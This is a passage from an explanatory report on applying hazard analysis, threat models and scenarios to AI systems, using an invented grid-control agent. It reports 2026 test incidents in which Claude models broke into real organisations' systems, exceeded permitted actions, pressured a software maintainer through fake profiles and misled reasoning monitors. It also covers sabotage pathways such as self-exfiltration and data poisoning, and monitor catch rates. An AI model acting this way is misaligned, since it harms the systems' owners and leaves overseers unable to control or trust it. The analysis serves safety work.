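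The numbers for the first branch are invented. An unsafe command here is one that would black out the region if the checker let it through. If the agent sends one in 1% of years, and the checker misses 5% of them, the chance of a blackout is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05% a year

That is about one blackout in 2,000 years. But the calculation assumes that the checker is no worse at catching the agent's errors than errors in general. If both run on the same model, they may misunderstand the same situations. If the checker misses half of the agent's errors, the chance of a blackout is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year, which is ten times higher.

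The company could easily overlook this. Its engineers might test the checker on mistakes they had written themselves, measure a miss rate of 5%, and put that figure in the tree. They would need to test it on the agent's own mistakes, which are harder to collect because the agent makes few serious ones.

### Shared causes

Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. A simple model shows how quickly it weakens a safeguard. Let *s* be the share of the agent's errors that come from a blind spot it has in common with the checker. The checker misses all of these and 5% of the rest, so

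miss rate = *s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)

The last column of the table adds a second checker that runs on the same model and has the same blind spot. The two checkers' other misses are assumed to be independent.

| Errors from the common blind spot | Miss rate of one checker | Yearly chance of blackout, one checker | Yearly chance of blackout, two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0025% |
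| 10% | 14.5% | 0.145% | 0.102% |
| 47% | 50% | 0.50% | 0.47% |

With no common blind spot, the second checker makes a blackout twenty times less likely. In the bottom row, it reduces the risk by only about 5%. With a single checker, a blind spot that causes just one error in ten nearly triples the risk.

A single cause can also make several parts of an ordinary machine fail together. In an aircraft example that Koessler and Schuett take from the STPA handbook, wheel-speed signals may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, which can give two brake controllers the same wrong information at once. AI makes the problem worse because every copy of a model has the same weights. People can also pick up the model's errors. For example, a shift engineer who reads the agent's explanation before checking its schedule starts from the agent's account of the grid.

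The agent helps engineers update the relay settings, so the relays are not an independent safeguard, though a hurried analysis would give them a separate box under an AND gate. If the agent overestimates how much current a line can carry, it could send too much power down the line and also suggest a relay setting that allows the overload. The company can remove this common cause by keeping the agent out of relay updates. The checker could be a conventional simulation of power flows with its own measurements, which would also have faults, but probably different ones.

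### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst works forwards. They divide the system into components, list the ways each could fail, and trace the effects. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a "risk priority number". A few rows for the control room, again with invented scores, might look like this:

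| Component | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance database | A record is missing | The agent overloads a weakened line | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| Weather feed | It repeats old values without warning | The schedule leaves too little reserve | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Agent | It puts switching steps in the wrong order | A district loses power | 6 | 3 | 3 | 54 |
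| Software filter | Its limits are out of date | Unsafe commands pass | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Shift engineer | They approve the schedule unread | Errors reach the grid | 6 | 6 | 7 | 252 |

FMEA is good at finding dull problems, such as a weather feed that repeats yesterday's values, which someone working backwards from a blackout might never think of. The scores need more caution because they only put failures in order, so a severity of 10 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 5. A failure that blacked out the whole region, with scores of 10, 2 and 4, would have a product of 80 and rank below the weather feed.

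The analyst also considers the failures one at a time, so no single row contains a combination of them. A blackout may happen only if old weather data makes the schedule wrong and the engineer also fails to read it carefully, since either failure alone does little harm.

The agent's row is the hardest to finish. An engineer can list the ways a valve fails (it can stick open, stick closed or leak), but an agent that writes code, plans and email can fail in far more ways than anyone can list, including some that look like good work.

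### STPA and the control loop

A grid can also black out while every part works as designed. A relay correctly disconnects an overloaded line, the current shifts to neighbouring lines and overloads them, and their relays disconnect them too. Fault trees and FMEA tend to miss such accidents because analysts usually look for a broken part.

STPA treats accidents as failures of control. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) traces the method to an accident model that the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. The analysis has four stages.

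1. The analyst lists the losses that nobody is willing to accept, such as deaths in a blackout, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an overloaded line. Each hazard gives a constraint when turned around: the agent must keep every line within its limit.
2. The analyst draws the control structure. A controller sends commands to a process and gets feedback from it. The agent controls the generators and reads the grid measurements. The operators control the agent by confirming its breaker commands and by switching it off, and their feedback comes from screens and from the agent's own explanations. The developer controls the agent through updates but gets no grid data, so the diagram has an arrow going out and none coming back.
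3. For each command, the analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe control action: the controller fails to give the command, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time.
4. The analyst works out what could cause each unsafe action, and why a safe command might not be carried out.

The third stage could give these results for two commands on the grid:

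| Command | Not given | Given when dangerous | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent raises a generator's output | Another generator fails and nothing replaces its power | The line leaving the power station is already full | The increase comes before a second line is back in service | Output stays high after demand has fallen |
| An operator switches the agent off | Harmful commands continue | The agent is halfway through a switching plan | The overload has already spread | The operator restarts the agent before anyone finds the fault |

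In the fourth stage, the analyst might trace a late shutdown to a screen that shows the agent's own summary of the grid, or to an operator who lacks the authority to stop a system that saves money. Many causes involve the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls. A controller can follow sound rules and still do harm if this picture is false, as with the missing maintenance record, or when an operator believes the agent is off while a program it started is still running on the engineering workstation.

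Koessler and Schuett expect STPA to be more useful for controlling AI systems than for aligning them. STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, so they suggest starting with a bow tie diagram and keeping STPA for complex problems. STPA's inventors say it finds more causes of accidents than other methods do. Other specialists think it may find different causes rather than more of them, which is a good reason to combine methods.

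### STPA applied to frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and may not be trustworthy. He studied one loss, the theft of the company's secrets. He chose one of 18 hazards, in which the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes.

Some of the causes were technical, such as a reset command failing without anyone checking that it worked. Others were human or organisational. In one scenario, the safety team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent and security staff lack the authority to insist. In another, the agent persuades a human reviewer that suspicious work is harmless.

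Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. He compared his results with an earlier safety argument for the same scenario that did not aim to be complete, and he accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The company was also imagined, so he had no staff to interview. He recommends a pilot on a real system, with one or two people analysing a single threat and recording the cost and any new findings.

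Google's experience suggests that such a pilot would need only modest staff time. Two engineers there spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a software service. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, though this was judged in hindsight.

Mylius also suggests that AI could do part of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, traceable steps. This would save labour, but it could bring back the common-cause problem. If the grid company used a copy of the agent's model to list the agent's hazards, the list might have the same blind spots as the agent.

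Rismani and colleagues see a difficulty in the first stage, because engineers have usually applied STPA where everyone agrees on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. People disagree much more about harms from AI, which often depend on context. For example, if the grid agent has to disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, the cheapest choice might be the same poor district every time. The company has to decide whether that counts as a loss before the analysis can cover it.

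### Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence

Other researchers have applied hazard analysis to AI far beyond the grid agent. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it can take control from humanity. At the top is a global catastrophe, which requires all six of these conditions:

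- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI able to start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

They also marked where five kinds of intervention could help: setting up review boards for risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. They gave no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain.

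This restraint was sensible because the conditions are not independent. Giving each of the six a 50% chance and multiplying yields 1.6%. But Barrett and Baum mention Nick Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter a superintelligence already able to dominate the world. If he is right, the sixth condition is almost certain once the others hold, and the result doubles to 3.1%. A superintelligence clever enough to escape containment might also be able to hide unsafe goals from its designers, which would raise the figure again.

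Barrett and Baum marked one gate in their tree "AND/OR?" because they were unsure which type it should be. The gate joins four kinds of safety measure that designers could build in beforehand, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later correction. Any one of these might be enough, or the AI might be safe only if all four work. Suppose each measure has an independent 20% chance of failing. If one success is enough, safety fails only when all four measures do, with a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four are necessary, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Finding out which gate is correct would matter far more than better estimates for the individual measures.

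Koessler and Schuett object that fault trees reduce complicated causes to yes-or-no events in a straight chain, and that this model covers only takeover by a single, extremely capable AI. Both criticisms are fair. The tree cannot represent the gradual loss of control described earlier, which involves no self-improving AI and no moment of escape. It is mainly useful for getting people who disagree about superintelligence to say which of the six conditions they doubt.

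### Human-factors studies of imagined AGI

Human factors is the study of how people and machines work together. In *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems* (2020), Salmon, Carden and Hancock used the test case of Prometheus, an AGI that the physicist Max Tegmark imagined in a book. They considered fifteen categories of human-factors method and concluded that all could contribute to AGI design, though some would need extending.

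The group then chose a more specific machine, the AGI combat aircraft mentioned in the section on lists. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) gave a first analysis, and a fuller 2024 study by Salmon and colleagues combined two methods. In the first, analysts map a system's purposes, functions and equipment, then "break" an item on the map and consider what follows. In the second, they map how tasks, people and machines depend on one another for information, then break the links between them. In the grid example, an analyst might break the link between the maintenance office and the agent and so identify the risk of a burnt-out line.

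Besides poor performance and enfeeblement, the aircraft study identified risks from goal alignment, superintelligence and over-control. The findings depend heavily on what the researchers imagined, and nobody can yet check them against a real aircraft.

These methods don't seem to have influenced the companies that build AI. *Managing the risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Salmon et al., 2023) found little evidence that the field of human factors was affecting AGI development. The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* describes a three-year project to design and test controls for AGI, including some outside the AGI system itself, such as regulation, operating procedures and monitoring.

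### The 2026 test incidents

Real incidents in 2026 involved false process models of the kind an STPA analyst looks for. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. A later search found a fourth incident.

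Anthropic's first explanation was that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original records and changed the evidence in front of them. The results differed by model:

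- Claude Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation. Stronger signs that the environment was real hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown the same outputs without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Clues that nobody had authorised it made the model much less likely to continue.
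- An internal research model investigated whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It later noticed the mistake and stopped, but in most of the reruns it carried on.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, favouring whatever let them continue the task. The choice of safeguard depends on why a controller is mistaken. If its information is poor, better information should help, as it did with Opus 4.7, but this helps much less if the controller interprets information to suit its task.

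The people running the tests had a false process model too, because they believed the models were cut off from the internet. Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what testers had permitted in nine of 43 runs of a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Isolation therefore deals with only one cause, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's operational security and the models' behaviour.

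The September assessment also gives a real example of a misled checker. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The team that reviews the grid agent's logs each week should therefore look at the raw measurements before reading the agent's explanation of them.

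### Where the methods break down

An engineer can trace a pump failure to a worn bearing and then to poor lubrication, but for the agent, the fault tree stops at "sends an unsafe command". Touzet and colleagues explain that developers create a current model by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, rather than assembling it from parts they have designed, and that they have no complete blueprint of the result. The grid company can still analyse everything around the agent, including its permissions, its data and the people who supervise it.

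The agent's behaviour also changes between versions. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. An error rate measured on last year's agent could be far too high or too low for this year's. The company should repeat the analysis after each update and whenever it changes the agent's permissions. Mylius points out that a diagram of the control structure makes this easier because engineers can see which commands a change affects.

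The hardest problem is a controller that may have aims of its own. A misaligned agent could wait to act until the checker was offline or a tired operator was on shift, whereas a bearing can fail whether or not the backup pump is working. The checker's 5% miss rate is an average over ordinary errors, so it would not apply to errors the agent chose because the checker would miss them. Human attackers also choose their moment, which is why analysts use threat models for them. The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about this danger, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight.

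With STPA, an analyst can at least include deception as a cause without putting a number on it, as Mylius did with the persuaded reviewer. But someone has to think of the deception first, and a more capable system might find one that nobody had considered. The finished analysis is also a guide to the system's weak points. Koessler and Schuett warn that companies need to protect some bow tie diagrams because attackers could exploit them. The grid agent reads staff email, so the company's engineers should not email the fault tree to one another.

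## Threat models: from actor and capability to harm

Attackers choose when to act, so analysts of deliberate harm start with the attacker and work out what currently stops them. AI companies use the resulting threat models to decide which abilities to test for and how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards.

### The parts of a threat model

For the grid company, a threat model might look like this. The case is invented and deliberately general.

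| Part | Attack on the regional grid |
|---|---|
| Actor | A criminal group of about ten people who are good at breaking into computers but include no power engineers |
| Aim | To cause one blackout and extort money by threatening another |
| Resources | A few million dollars, several months, and any AI model on sale |
| Steps | Enter the company's systems; learn how this grid responds to disturbances; reach controls that matter; cause an outage that the relays and operators fail to contain; demand payment |
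| Obstacle | Understanding this particular grid takes an experienced power engineer, and the group cannot recruit one |
| Capability that would remove the obstacle | A model that can do the engineer's part of the work for people without the training |
| Harm | Up to four million people without electricity for two days, and probably some deaths |

The obstacle deserves the most attention, because a model adds to the danger only if it helps with something the group can't already do. Suppose the group has a 2% chance of getting through the engineering step and a 50% chance at each of the others. Raising the engineering step to 50% would multiply the group's overall chance of success by 25, while raising one of the other steps to 100% would only double it.

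The obstacle changes with the actor. A hostile state's cyber unit probably employs power engineers already, but it may be deterred by fear of retaliation, which no test of an AI model can measure. A resentful former employee of the grid company knows the grid but may not know how to break into it. Analysts therefore need at least three threat models for the same blackout, each with a different capability to watch.

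Sometimes no single obstacle is decisive. Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report on real misuse of its Claude models measures "uplift" (how much more harm someone can do with AI than without it) by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic considers the risk more pronounced across the attack as a whole than in the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws), which many commentators worry about most. It reasons that attackers can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. An analyst who looked only for the missing engineer could overlook a model that made every step a little quicker, so that a group able to attack one company a year could attack ten.

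Analysts also have to choose a baseline for measuring the model's help. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for one of its weapons thresholds, uses the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline is sensible because if each new model were compared only with its predecessor, every increase might look acceptably small, even if ten of them together had removed the obstacle to causing harm.

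### From threat models to thresholds at DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, connects threat models to thresholds more explicitly than most frameworks do. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for such a path. In the grid example, that set would not include skill at breaking into computers, since the criminals already have it.

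Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added tracked capability levels, which apply to harm that is "significant" but not severe. The framework covers four domains:

| Domain | Type of level | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Not specified |
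| | Critical | Help the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
| Machine learning research and misalignment | Tracked | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight so well that DeepMind can't rule out its significantly undermining human control | Not specified |
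| | Critical (acceleration) | Speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, in actual use | 3 |
| | Critical (automation) | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a RAND scale for protecting a model's weights from theft. DeepMind added Level 2+, which has extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

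Before the first external release of a new frontier model, DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations, which test the model on the specific scenarios in the company's threat models. Testers try to give the model the tools and extra computing power that real users might add. Each critical level has an alert threshold set slightly below it, to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses this threshold, DeepMind analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, DeepMind must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and an internal governance body must accept the safety case before release.

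The distance between the alert and the critical level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose the critical level in the grid example is solving 80% of a set of simulated engineering problems, and scores rise by about 15 points between assessments. An alert at 65% would leave no room for error. If forecasts can be wrong by 20 points, as the earlier evidence on benchmark scores suggests, the alert should be closer to 45%. It should be even lower if the safeguard takes longer to build than the time between assessments.

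In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research organisation GovAI reviews the framework and welcomes its tracked levels because they prompt action before a risk becomes severe. But the reviewer points out that the two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which DeepMind does not explain. The reviewer also calls the tracked level for misalignment notably vague, because nobody outside DeepMind can tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

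Both criticisms are fair, and the first also applies to the cyber level, which specifies an amount of harm but not the ability needed to cause it. An outsider therefore can't check that level without seeing DeepMind's threat models. The wording "cannot rule out" also means that a model could reach the tracked level because the tests had become too easy to be informative, even if it was no more dangerous than the last model. That is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the level partly a measure of how good the tests are.

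### Why DeepMind merged research and misalignment

Earlier versions of the framework treated misalignment as a separate, exploratory domain concerned with signs of deceptive reasoning. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gave the reasoning that led towards the merger. A model that can speed up AI research to a destabilising degree could be misused, but it might also act without direction, and developers would probably build it into the process that makes and deploys other models. DeepMind therefore extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of such models. Version 3.1 then combined the two domains. The GovAI review presumes that DeepMind did this because the domains have similar threat models and need similar safeguards.

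The merger makes sense inside an AI company, where strict access controls would help against both sabotage by a misaligned model and theft of the model. It fits the grid less well, because the harm there depends on the agent's access, and an agent that is mediocre at AI research could still do great damage from a control room. The tracked level partly fills this gap, since it concerns evading oversight and requires no research skill. DeepMind's periodic assessments at that level also cover external deployments, though the developer would need to know what permissions the grid company had given the agent.

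### When the AI is the actor

An analyst of misuse can usually assume that some of a model's millions of users will want to cause harm, so the important questions are what the model can do and who can access it. When the AI itself is the actor, its aim is the most uncertain part of the threat model. For example, an AI agent managing a power grid may be able to hide a changed relay setting but have no tendency to do so. If it does have that tendency, every copy of the model probably shares it.

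*Threat Model Literature Review*, published in 2022 by Kenton, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, sorts existing accounts of catastrophe from misaligned AI by technical cause and by the path from that cause to disaster. One cause is specification gaming, in which training feedback rewards the wrong behaviour. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which the feedback is right but the system learns a different goal that becomes visible only in new situations. The paths to disaster include an AI that seeks power and harm from interactions among many systems.

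The threat model they adopted for their own team combines both causes. In it, training on human feedback produces an AI that plans ahead and pursues a goal its developers didn't intend. The AI seeks power and behaves well during training to avoid correction. Its developers don't notice because they can't read its internal workings well enough, and decision-makers don't understand the danger in time.

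On the grid, the agent's permissions would be its resources, and the weekly log review and the software filter would be its obstacles. The capability to monitor would be skill at getting past those obstacles unnoticed. This closely matches DeepMind's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. But DeepMind can accept a model at that level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. It allows no similar exemption for misuse, because the harmful intent there comes from the user.

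The exemption is logical but hard to use safely. A model at that level may be able to detect when it is being tested and get around basic oversight, so good behaviour in tests is weakest as evidence at the level where DeepMind would rely on it.

In 2022 nearly all of this was theory. Since then, models have misbehaved in realistic settings, though mostly not in the way that threat model describes. Anthropic's April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview found no dangerous, coherent goals in the model, but found that it would take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions had actively hidden what they were doing.

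A later model, Mythos 5, went further in the UK AI Security Institute test mentioned in the previous section. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, an agent reportedly tried to get malicious code into a public software project to solve the exercise, and used fake online profiles to pressure the person in charge of the project.

This case and the break-ins described earlier look more like specification gaming than attempts to gain power. The models deceived people and broke into systems because doing so helped with a task somebody had set. An AI therefore does not need an aim of its own to behave like an attacker. The grid agent might do so while pursuing its assigned aim of supplying electricity reliably at low cost, if it learned to treat safeguards as obstacles.

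The incidents provide little evidence about an AI that hides its aims well, and it remains unclear from them whether decision-makers will react in time. According to a follow-up letter from Casar's office, Anthropic's earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and the company began its search only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

### Threat models in Anthropic's policy and risk reports

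Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain how Anthropic chose its threat models, describe them, present the evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The policy sets four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon.
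- AI that can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of these kinds.
- AI that an organisation relies on heavily, with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on its own and deceive, so that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- AI that can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to five times the cost, or automation that plausibly explains a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

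Anthropic calls these "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage depends a good deal on usage. A model that nobody trusted with anything important would not cross it, however capable it was. This makes it a better threshold than one based only on test scores.

Earlier versions of the policy attached a fixed list of controls to each level. Anthropic found such lists too rigid for future models, so it now recommends that developers make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. It won't promise to meet all its industry-wide recommendations alone, arguing that a careless competitor could set the pace of development if responsible developers stopped.

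Anthropic's threshold for new weapons shows how a threat model can shape a threshold's wording. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold to fit the threat better. It now concerns a well-resourced team whose obstacle is recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if the team could use it in place of that specialist for the whole project. The following month, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model had not crossed the threshold, but that this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore be quite dangerous without crossing the threshold, because the threshold covers only the one path to harm that its developer chose.

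Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, gives criteria for choosing threat models. The harm must be both large and reasonably likely, AI must clearly add to it, and the scenario must be plausible in light of history. For example, Anthropic gives lower priority to types of attack that have been rare, unless there is a specific reason to think AI will change that. It gives extra weight to threats that would come with little warning and to those whose study would help with other threats. It prefers to examine a few threat models closely rather than cover many superficially.

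The report describes eight pathways for sabotage by AI. Each could help bring about a catastrophe, though none is one in itself. For each pathway, Anthropic considers how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest action would be, then rates the obstacles.

| Pathway | How often | How difficult | Protection from the model's lack of harmful tendencies | Protection from monitoring |
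|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research slightly badly, in many places | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
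| Running inside the company for a long time without permission | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Distorting decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |

Frequency matters because repeated misbehaviour is easier to catch. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands made by most Anthropic employees' coding agents. In one set of 187 simulated attacks, the supervisor caught 91%. Multiplying these two rates suggests that it would flag a single act of sabotage about 9% of the time. With twenty independent acts, it would have an 85% chance of flagging at least one.

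This calculation is rough. The supervisor also reads an agent's earlier actions, which improves the odds. But it raised around 10,000 alarms a week. AI filtered these further, and a researcher then read summaries and only about 20 full transcripts, so a flagged act could still have escaped human attention.

The same distinction is useful on the grid. If the agent gave slightly poor advice about relay settings every week, no single instance would look suspicious, but an engineer could find the pattern by comparing a year's worth with an independent calculation. A single hidden change leaves no such pattern, so the company has to prevent it or catch it the first time.

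Anthropic raised its rating of the sabotage risk from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" in August. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it was less sure of its assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines the August argument, in which Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, Anthropic multiplies the probability, the expected harm and the share of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts the arithmetic but doubts its value when nobody can measure the terms. Much of Anthropic's case depends on the claim that current models are bad at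 acting covertly, and Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if that one did.

Outside checks on this reasoning are still limited. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February section did not adequately support its conclusion.

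### Where threat models mislead

The most common weakness of threat models is that they cover only dangers people have already imagined. Anthropic claims in its August report that its eight pathways are sufficient for judging the overall risk, but Mowshowitz disagrees. A company that shows it can handle eight dangers it prepared for has learned little about a ninth. The list would be better evidence about overall risk if the company had designed its safeguards without it.

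Anthropic already replied in the February report that nearly all the catastrophic risk from sabotage would come through one of the eight pathways, or through something similar enough for the same defences to work. This is plausible for broad measures such as monitoring and access limits, but less so for an argument that a model lacks the skill for a specific pathway, because an unlisted pathway might need a different skill.

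The scope of a threat model can also change. In February, Anthropic's sabotage threat included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Mowshowitz reports that the August version excludes honest mistakes. He argues that this leaves out harm an AI does incidentally while pursuing something else, which he thinks describes most of the year's incidents. He also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. For the grid company this is a serious omission, and DeepMind's framework is the better starting point because it has a cyber domain.

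Thresholds for individual models also do little to address the piecemeal help discussed earlier. If the criminal group combined several companies' products, each model might stay below its developer's threshold while the combination replaced the missing engineer. DeepMind partly addresses this by testing models with added tools and considering the systems people are likely to build with them, but it can hardly test every combination with other companies' products.

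One solution is to measure results. DeepMind's acceleration threshold depends on whether AI has actually sped up AI progress, regardless of how many models were responsible. This works for research, where the effect builds up over months and the company can observe it. It would be useless for a blackout, because the first result is the harm itself.

DeepMind also considers other companies' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If a rival's public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another adds little risk. Several developers could each correctly reason this way while the total danger to the grid kept growing. Anthropic's policy requires an estimate of its models' absolute risk as well, which at least makes the total harder to ignore. The grid company should plan for the most dangerous combination of parts an attacker can obtain, whoever made them.

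Finally, the obstacles to an attack may have little to do with the model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in protection. The model did not have to change for the gap to open, and a capability test would not have revealed it. Obstacles can also appear without a change to the model. DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach its cyber level, partly because defenders can use AI and society can adapt.

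Defenders of capability thresholds can answer that a threshold only starts the analysis. Both companies go on to examine safeguards and the scale of deployment, and a developer can test its model long before it knows how every customer will use it. That is a good reason to keep using thresholds, but developers still can't see most of the obstacles that protect a particular grid. If the power company let its agent open circuit breakers without an operator's confirmation, the criminals would face one fewer obstacle, but no model's capability score would change.

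## Scenarios: analysing risks across different futures

An analyst who builds a threat model usually assumes that the surrounding world will stay as it is, including the number of trained operators, the kind of attacker and the way neighbours run their grids. All of this can change over ten years, and some dangers come mostly from such changes. For example, the grid company becomes too dependent on its agent only if it stops training operators, and a foreign state has more reason to attack the grid if it expects a war.

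Scenarios let an analyst vary those surroundings deliberately. RAND developed scenario planning in the 1960s, according to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019). *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (2024) uses the history of atomic technology to argue that a technology's effects depend on when and where it emerges. It therefore recommends that analysts develop scenarios of AI and of society together.

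CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a one-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. In one of the scenarios, AGI arrived within five years. The exercise identified risks that no test of a model's abilities would reveal, including slow adoption of AI, excessive reliance on it and rivalry between great powers.

Scenarios of rivalry between states should also consider what could prevent a war. RAND researchers examined six ways AI could contribute to one, including an attack by a state that fears a rival's coming advantage. They concluded that AI was unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because nuclear deterrence and leaders' habit of managing crises would still restrain states.

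### Exploring, narrating and working backwards

Exploratory scenarios compare several futures. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) introduces eight, which differ partly in whether AGI development is centralised or decentralised. A narrative scenario follows one future in much more detail, which requires explaining how each event leads to the next.

Backcasting starts from an outcome and works back to the present. In a June 2024 workshop described by RAND (2025), participants imagined themselves in a desirable future and described pathways that could have led there, using history as a guide. The grid company might start from a 2036 in which power is cheap and reliable and enough people can run the grid without the agent. If training them takes eight years, as in the earlier example, the company has to start by 2028.

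People can also act out a scenario. Avin (2024) considers workshops, scenarios and role-play perhaps the most promising tools for exploring AI futures, since individual experts tend to predict poorly and their disagreements can paralyse an audience. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants respond to an acute national crisis under a simulated National Security Advisor. A similar exercise at the grid company would quickly show whether anyone on the night shift has the authority to suspend the agent.

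### Morphological analysis step by step

Morphological analysis is a systematic way to generate exploratory scenarios. The analyst chooses the uncertain dimensions, lists possible values for each, removes inconsistent combinations and groups the rest, then tests plans against each group.

Suppose the grid company chooses three dimensions:

- **Timeline:** AGI arrives by 2030, between 2031 and 2045, or later.
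- **Takeoff:** AI goes from AGI to superintelligence within months (fast) or over many years (gradual).
- **Leading developers:** one, a few or many.

This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The company excludes combinations that pair a fast takeoff with many leaders, because small differences in starting date would soon become large differences in ability. It also excludes those with many leaders by 2030, since few organisations can afford the largest training runs.

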